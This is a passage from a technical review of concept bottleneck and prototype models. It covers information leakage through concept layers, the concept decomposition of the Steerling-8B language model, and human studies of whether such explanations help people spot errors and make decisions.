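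The equation explains why. The new model computes

*W*F*W*₂ReLU(*W*₁*f*(*x*)),

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ belong to the concept encoder. The matrices *W*F and *W*₂ still merge into one, so with enough concepts the label predictor can act as an ordinary classifier on the hidden layer. Random strings presumably lower accuracy because a hidden layer trained to imitate their scores keeps less information about the photograph.

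The researchers recovered about three points of accuracy by also training the label predictor to imitate the ordinary linear classifier. This encourages the predictor to extract whatever information the ordinary classifier used, even if none of the named concepts describe it. The researchers acknowledge that such models need further checks for leakage.

They also propose testing a list of concepts before training. For each image, they turn the scores of the 100 best-matching concepts into shares *p*ⱼ that sum to one and compute the entropy, −Σ*p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ. A suitable list should have low entropy, because a few concepts match each image much better than the rest. If all 100 matched equally well, the entropy would be ln 100, or 4.61.

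| Concepts | ImageNet100, SAIL | ImageNet100, CLIP | CUB, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant (from GPT-3, or CUB's attributes) | 3.66 | 4.48 | 4.46 |
| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.48 | 4.42 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.56 | 4.54 |

The test works well on ImageNet100 with SAIL, an alternative to CLIP. With CLIP, it cannot distinguish GPT-3's concepts from Roman law concepts, and it scores the Roman law concepts as more suitable for birds than the attributes people chose to describe birds. Tapli and colleagues nevertheless report a clear separation across all datasets and models.

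### Fewer concepts per class

Restricting the number of concepts each class can use is a more direct defence. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, argue that even a concept layer that nobody has trained can leak information, and they introduce the *number of effective concepts* (NEC) to control this. It is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (number of non-zero weights in the label predictor) / (number of classes).

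They compare models at the same NEC, for example by their accuracy with five concepts per class. With 2,048 free weights, a class score can be any weighted sum of the encoder's output, but with five it must be a combination of five rows of *W*c, and a combination of five random rows is unlikely to classify well.

Their own model, VLG-CBM, also replaces CLIP's whole-image scores with detections from Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for each concept in a region of the photograph. They report that it clearly outperforms earlier label-free models, especially at low NEC.

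A low NEC doesn't help if a single concept encodes the class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave every VLG-CBM concept a random name and ran the detector again. In the examples shown, one or two of these concepts were enough to predict the class correctly.

The cause is how VLG-CBM labels its training images. It searches for a concept only in photographs of the classes for which the concept was proposed. Suppose "gsankm" was proposed only for the harbour finch. Whenever the detector draws a box in a photograph of a harbour finch, however arbitrary, the image is labelled as containing "gsankm". No other species gets that label, so the encoder learns to predict "gsankm" by recognising harbour finches. The same would happen with "yellow bill" if the detector never looked for yellow bills on other species, and a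 reader would have much less reason to be suspicious. The researchers also built a version that searches for every concept in every image, which removes this clue to the species.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) compared several label-free models with an ordinary concept model trained on human labels. VLG-CBM largely avoided leakage on one dataset, but it also predicted the labels poorly there. On CelebA, its leakage was 92%, against 41% for the ordinary model and 42% for LaBo, another design that takes its concepts from a language model.

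LaBo and the ordinary model had similar figures for different reasons. LaBo leaked a little through every concept, while the ordinary model leaked mostly through a few, above all "big lips" and "bald". A developer could inspect or remove those two concepts, but that approach does not work when the leak is spread over every concept. Debole and colleagues also found that a simple baseline had the most leakage on CelebA even though it predicted the concepts better than the other label-free models. So replacing human labels with a better automatic labeller may improve concept accuracy without reducing leakage.

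*AnyBottle* (2026) starts with an empty bottleneck and adds concepts one at a time. It draws them from a pool found without labels, for example by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An ordinary classifier trained on the same encoder acts as a teacher. Each round adds the concept that best explains the bottleneck's errors on inputs where it disagrees with the teacher. Training randomly cuts off the concepts late in this order, so the model learns to predict from any number of the early ones. It can then use few concepts for easy inputs and more for hard ones.

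On six image and two text datasets, AnyBottle reportedly needed fewer concepts than other label-free models, represented them more consistently, and stayed close to the ordinary classifier in accuracy. A shorter list of concepts is much easier to check. But this selection rule favours concepts that help reproduce the teacher's answers, and a feature that identifies the class without appearing to would do that very well.

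### A concept vocabulary for a language model

Text classifiers can use the same approach with a short list of concepts. Madsen and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues (2025), who used ChatGPT to define concepts for film reviews, Yelp reviews and news. For the AG News dataset, the concepts included world, sport, business and technology news, which are almost the same as the dataset's own labels. A general language model needs far more concepts, because it has to predict text about anything.

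Madsen and colleagues built the vocabulary for Steerling-8B, their 8-billion-parameter model, from the kind of text the model would be trained on. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages and had another language model tag each one, which produced about 14 million distinct tags. They grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final vocabulary has 33,732 labels. Nearly all are topics, but about 80 describe tone and 38 describe references to demographic groups. A smaller model then applied these labels to the 11 billion passages of the training data.

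The labels became less accurate at each step. A language model rated their relevance on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.62 for the original tags, 3.50 for the concepts derived from them, and 2.94 for the smaller model's labels. Madsen and colleagues counted any score of 2 or more as a success.

They also showed people words typical of the passages with a given label and asked them to score possible names for those words, without telling them where the names came from. Over 34 concepts, the machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people averaged 3.50. This is good evidence that the names suit the passages. To test whether the names also suit what Steerling learned, Madsen and colleagues gave a language model each concept's name and the words that the concept makes most likely in Steerling's output. The average match in the final model was 3.81 out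 of 5.

### Named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens by starting with masked positions and filling them in, in whatever order it is most confident about. At each position, the transformer produces a vector *h*. An ordinary language model would compute the score of each possible token *y* directly from this vector, as *h* · *W*y. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

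*h* = *k̂* + *û* + ε

*k̂* = Σᵢ *k*ᵢ*K*ᵢ

*û* = Σⱼ *u*ⱼ*U*ⱼ

Here *k*ᵢ is the estimated probability that named concept *i* is present, and *K*ᵢ is a learned vector for that concept. The numbers *u*ⱼ and vectors *U*ⱼ do the same for the roughly 101,000 unnamed concepts, three times the number of named ones. The remainder, ε, is whatever the other two parts leave out. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at any position.

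The passage labels don't indicate which words express a concept, so training combines the probabilities over the masked positions in a passage:

*k*(passage) = 1 − Πₜ(1 − *k*ₜ)

If a concept has a probability of 0.5 at one position and 0.4 at another, its probability for the passage is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Another loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce the part of *h* that the correct named concepts wouldn't explain. A third loss discourages correlation between the named and unnamed parts, but, as with concept whitening, uncorrelated parts can still share information.

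Since ε is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to the original *h*. At inference, the concept layer therefore doesn't block any information, and the remainder works as a side channel. Training discourages the model from relying on this channel by randomly switching off part of ε. Madsen and colleagues tried removing ε altogether, but the model's performance suffered too much.

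They measure how much of the output comes from concepts by

(|*k̂* · *W*y| + |*û* · *W*y|) / (|*k̂* · *W*y| + |*û* · *W*y| + |ε · *W*y|).

The concept share was 0.876 before the final round of instruction training and 0.893 after it. The remainder accounts for a little over a tenth, but the measure counts named and unnamed concepts together. For example, if named concepts add 2 points to the score of the word "goal", unnamed ones add 6 and the remainder adds 1, the concept share is 8/9, or 0.89, although the named concepts supplied only 22% of the score. The share would be the same if the named concepts added 6 points and the unnamed ones 2. Measuring how much of the output has a readable explanation requires the named concepts' contribution by itself.

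### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues define a faithful explanation by two conditions. *Agreement* requires the explanation to predict how much an intervention will change the output:

|Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ,

where Δℓ is the actual change in a token's score, Δℓ̂ is the predicted change, and ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. *Validity* requires the intervention to be of a kind the model was trained to handle. If someone deletes a word by replacing it with a blank that the model has never encountered, the result may reflect its confusion about the blank.

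For concepts, agreement is exact at the output layer. If "football" adds 1.5 points to "goal", removing it and keeping the other parts fixed lowers that score by exactly 1.5. But this follows from simple addition and would hold for any way of dividing *h* into parts, including 33,732 arbitrary ones. Madsen and colleagues therefore add three requirements for a model to count as inherently interpretable: the concepts must take part in the computation, their names must describe them accurately, and together they must account for a stated share of the output. Their example of leakage is a concept called "sports" that also contains information about gender. It could satisfy agreement but would fail the requirement about names, and it could let a bias pass through the concept layer unnoticed.

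Validity is a better reason to choose a diffusion model. Steerling is trained on text with masked words, so masking a word to test its importance produces a kind of input it was trained on. But Madsen and colleagues score input words with integrated gradients, which averages the model's sensitivity over a series of blends between the mask's vector and the word's vector. They claim that these blends lie within the training distribution, although the model was trained only on the unblended vectors.

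Madsen and colleagues' attempts to steer Steerling show why validity matters. To make the model write about a concept, they add the concept's vector *K*ᵢ to the internal vectors at several layers of the transformer. The effect passes through later layers, so the exact sum at the output no longer predicts it. After the main training run, the model did not respond to about a third of the concepts, however strongly their vectors were added. Madsen and colleagues concluded that the model had never encountered such additions, and added four short training phases to teach it to respond.

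A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and for its quality. Before the extra training, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. Further training, including the new phases, raised the steering scores to 1.25 and 1.06. Steering therefore expresses a concept more strongly than prompting, but the text is considerably lower in quality.

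### Performance against ordinary language models

Guide Labs compared Steerling with openly available models of similar size. The table shows average percentage scores across seven tests for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
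| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the base model as within about 10% of the others' average, which is roughly right, but the instruction-trained version is 26% below. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, which could explain much of the gap. However, most of them date from 2023 and 2024, and stronger models of this size have appeared since. The comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the concept layer, because the models also differ in their data and training methods.

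A better test is to train the same model with and without concepts on the same data. Madsen and colleagues did this with much smaller models, both diffusion models and ordinary next-token predictors. The concept layer only slightly shifted the relation between computing power and prediction error, and they base their claim of a small, fixed penalty on this result. But the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, compared with 4% in Steerling. They acknowledge that this handicaps the smallest concept models and makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is.

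Their formula, fitted to the small models, predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the measured 2.72 for such a long extrapolation. Its predictions for larger models are much less certain. Its estimate of the lowest error a diffusion model with concepts could ever reach is 1.94, with a 90% interval from about 0.14 to 2.47.

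## What people can do with the explanations

Tests of faithfulness don't show whether an explanation helps people. A birdwatcher may be unable to make sense of the scores in a faithful explanation, and Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that an unfaithful one can still improve people's decisions. Studies of people instead test whether users can notice the model's errors, predict its output, or decide better with its help.

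### Noticing wrong answers

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies, each with 50 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two kinds of heat map. One came from Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method, and the other from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the photograph. They hid the names of the bird species so that nobody could answer from knowledge of birds.

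In the *agreement* task, participants saw one of the model's answers with its explanation and judged whether the answer was right. In the *distinction* task, they saw explanations for four species side by side and picked the species they thought was correct, so random guessing would give 25% accuracy. The last column covers only photographs that the model had classified correctly.

| Explanation | Right answers believed (%) | Wrong answers believed (%) | Correct species picked from four (%) |
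|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that people tend to believe a model's answer when it comes with an explanation, even if the answer is wrong. But their study had no group without explanations, so they can't show that the explanations caused the belief. With 50 participants, ProtoPNet's 53.6% is also too close to 50% to distinguish from chance. The difference between the first two columns is more informative. It is 20 percentage points for ProtoPNet and only 3 for ProtoTree, so ProtoPNet's explanations gave people some hint that an answer was wrong.

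Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so unfamiliarity with decision trees doesn't explain ProtoTree's result. Asking participants to find the first step they disagreed with didn't help.

The results of the distinction task are harder to interpret for prototype networks. After pilot studies, Kim and colleagues simplified the displays by leaving out ProtoPNet's scores and weights and asking people to decide only the last two steps of ProtoTree. When the model's answer was wrong, people found the correct species only 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet. There are no such figures for the prototype networks, so the task doesn't show whether their explanations help people recover from an error.

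Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, divided 180 students into nine groups, one of which saw a bird classifier's answers without explanations. After some practice, the students predicted which images the classifier would get right. The five groups that had seen heat maps did not do significantly better than the group without explanations.

The title is broader than this experiment supports. The heat maps came from Grad-CAM and four other post-hoc methods, and the classifier, VGG-16, has no attention weights, so the result is not direct evidence in the 2019 dispute. With about 20 students per group, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest benefit. Students did significantly better with two other kinds of post-hoc explanation. One scored the influence of named concepts, such as stripes, and the other showed how the image would have to differ for the classifier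 to give a different answer. This is somewhat encouraging for designers of concept models, although the students did not use one.

### Judging similarity and guessing the output

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the patch it matched. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's own scores was 0.06, close to zero. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks. Neither differed significantly from zero, and the reported p-values are consistent with a comparison of only about ten data points, so the ProtoPNet result is very uncertain.

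Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticised this design in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. They argued that people use rating scales inconsistently and that ProtoPNet's rectangles often cover more than the area that matched. They also objected that Kim and colleagues had sorted the prototypes by species and hidden the scores, whereas ProtoPNet uses all of its prototypes and their scores.

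Davoodi and colleagues also ran their studies on Mechanical Turk and required participants to pass a qualification test first. They replaced the rectangles with outlines of the area that matched most strongly, and the ratings with simple choices. They tested six prototype networks on birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives.

| Network | Prototypes that people found acceptable (%) | Matches that people found similar (%) | Model's output guessed correctly (%) |
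|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95 | 43 | 93 |
| ProtoTree | 90 | 35 | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 66 | 40 | 96 |
| ProtoPool | 61 | 32 | 49 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60 | 35 | 90 |
| SPARROW | 52 | 37 | 85 |

The middle column shows that people rejected more than half of the matches for every prototype network, even with better outlines and simpler questions. The mismatch that Kim and colleagues reported was therefore probably not just a product of their study design. This result also agrees with the experiments in which Hoffmann and colleagues altered photographs.

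The results in the last column look much better, but participants didn't always need to look at the bird to do the task. They saw the ten strongest prototypes, each with a relative score and a number standing for its species, and guessed which number the model had chosen. If seven of the ten prototypes have the number 12, then 12 is the obvious guess. Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which these ten prototypes gave the same answer as the full set. People can evidently follow how most of these networks add up their evidence. That is an advantage over a black box, but it doesn't help them judge whether the evidence is good.

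ProtoPool did badly because each of its prototypes belongs to several classes. Its outputs also depend on many prototypes. When the researchers kept only the ten strongest, just 12% of its outputs on birds stayed the same.

### How many concepts people can check

Concept models give people named features to check, but the lists can be long. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 people to mark which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present in each of ten photographs. The display used these marks to calculate scores for four classes, and the highest-scoring class counted as the prediction of the model's output. A fourth group saw example images for each class instead of concepts.

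| Explanation | Median seconds per photograph | Present concepts that people found (%) | Model's output predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 | 71.7 | 64.8 |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 | 56.8 | 63.6 |
| Example images | 11.6 | – | 60.0 |

The researchers chose photographs for which identifying the concepts correctly would always have led to the model's output, so the errors in the last column come from mistakes in identifying concepts. The simulated experts of Koh and colleagues never made such mistakes. The participants in this study missed more than a quarter of the concepts that were present, even when they had only eight to check.

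Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts, a limit based largely on what participants said they preferred. When participants could trade simplicity against correctness, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Their ability to find concepts had already dropped at 16, and nobody tried the task with more than 32, so the results don't show a threshold at 32. Still, the bird model of Koh and colleagues has 112 concepts, far more than most of these participants wanted.

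### Deciding with the help of a concept model

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) used only six concepts per task. In their first experiment, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent with the help of concepts such as "time pressure". In the second, 342 people decided whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow, with concepts such as "striped chest". The researchers expected people to be familiar with emails but to find the email concepts vague, and expected the opposite for birds.

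Each participant classified ten items, of which the model got eight right, and rated their confidence in each answer. One group had no help and a second saw the model's label. A third group also saw which concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could switch these concepts on or off and see whether the label changed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Help | Emails | Sparrows |
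|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and adjustable concepts | 83 | 83 |

People who saw concepts did significantly better than people without help. After allowing for differences between participants and items, adjustable concepts multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.65 on emails and 1.98 on sparrows. But people who saw concepts did only two to four percentage points better than people who saw just the label, and the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment. The benefit was clearest when the model misclassified an email. People who could see the concepts but not change them were then right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

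Participants left most of the model's concept errors unchanged. They changed 22% of the wrong concepts on emails and 33% on sparrows, but also 9% of the correct concepts on emails and 5% on sparrows. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Thorough corrections could have helped a lot, since the sparrow model's label predictor classified all 59 test birds correctly when given the true concepts.

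On emails, accuracy was about the same whether people changed a concept (82%) or not (83%). On sparrows, they were right 88% of the time when they changed a concept and 79% when they didn't. However, people chose when to change a concept, and they may have done so mainly on photographs where the features were easy to see.

Bogani and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the people who never intervened. Accuracy on sparrows with adjustable concepts rose to 86%, which was just significantly better than with the label alone (p = 0.049). However, this compares the more active members of one group with everyone in another. The researchers acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains the whole gain, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement on emails. Yet the exclusion did raise the odds ratio for emails from 1.65 to 2.04, even though changing concepts had no measurable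 benefit in that task. One would expect such a rise if the people who intervened were simply more careful.

The researchers excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited for the sparrow experiment, mostly for failing attention checks. Most of those failures were in the group without the model's help. The exclusions probably left an unusually attentive comparison group, so they are unlikely to have exaggerated the model's benefit.

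Seeing the concepts had mixed effects on people's attitudes. In the sparrow task, participants were more confident when they could adjust the concepts than when they had no help. Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the groups that used it. But in both experiments, people who had changed concepts agreed less strongly than the label-only group that the model could do better than a novice. The model got 80% of the items right, more than the unaided participants did.

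The display also showed each concept only as detected or not detected, although the label predictor received a graded score. The instructions warned participants that the same detected concepts could lead to different labels, but a participant who saw this happen would have had no way to find out why.

### Skin specialists and card players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested a concept model with 12 doctors, consultants and trainees who had expertise in dermatology. Each participant diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and diagnosed seven of the ten photographs correctly. All participants could adjust its concepts, and half also saw heat maps.

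The specialists got 78.3% of the diagnoses right. Those who adjusted concepts scored 78.6% and the others 78.0%. Accuracy was higher with heat maps (81.7%, against 75.0% without), but 12 people are too few to establish a difference of that size. Nobody made diagnoses without the model, so the study can't show whether the model helped.

Furby and colleagues report one significant result. Participants agreed with the model's first answer in 65.6% of the cases where they adjusted concepts and in 81.8% of the others. Since 65.6% is close to the model's accuracy of 70%, the researchers conclude that adjusting concepts helped people to trust the model to the right degree. But people may have adjusted concepts because they disagreed with the answer, which would explain the figures at least as well. Agreeing about 70% of the time also shows well-placed trust only if people agree in the cases where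 the model is correct.

The specialists' adjustments often made the concepts more accurate but usually did not improve the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighted the concepts differently than the specialists did.

Their second study gave 104 people, mostly university staff and students, a model that suggested moves in Blackjack. Showing the concepts along with the suggestion improved the players' moves. With the more accurate of two models, players chose the best move 91.0% of the time with concepts and 84.6% without. Letting players adjust the concepts brought no significant further improvement. Players seemed to make most adjustments to see how the model would react, which is a reasonable use of a concept model, but the simulated tests never measured it.

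Blackjack is quite different from the tasks people usually build concept models for, and each group had only 13 players. Bogani and colleagues also criticise the controls, which made people move a slider to say whether a card was present.

### Better displays and more practice

Defenders of these networks can reply that most participants were beginners who had little time and awkward displays. In the studies by Kim and colleagues, ProtoPNet sessions averaged less than 14 minutes, and the researchers wanted tests with bird experts or people who would use the model in their work.

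Some evidence supports this reply. People guessed the output well when Davoodi and colleagues included the scores, and Bogani and colleagues found more useful interventions when the concepts were easy to see. Furby and colleagues found that participants adjusted concepts less as they gained experience. The Blackjack players had probably learned where to intervene rather than become bored, because they kept adjusting the concepts the model got wrong at a steady rate.

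There is little evidence on longer practice. Akula and Zhu followed eight people over several sessions and found that those shown heat maps improved less than those given no explanation, while those given other kinds of explanation improved more. Eight people are too few to support a conclusion, but the result is a reason to run a larger study.

A better display could also make people like an explanation more without making it more useful. In the studies by Kim and colleagues, participants said they would give up explanations only for a model that was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk uses. They also rated their understanding lower after learning how they had done on the task.

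Expertise won't necessarily protect users from an unfaithful explanation either. Hoffmann and colleagues' ProtoPNets had learned to rely on JPEG compression, but their explanations showed matching bird heads, which would probably have convinced an ornithologist.
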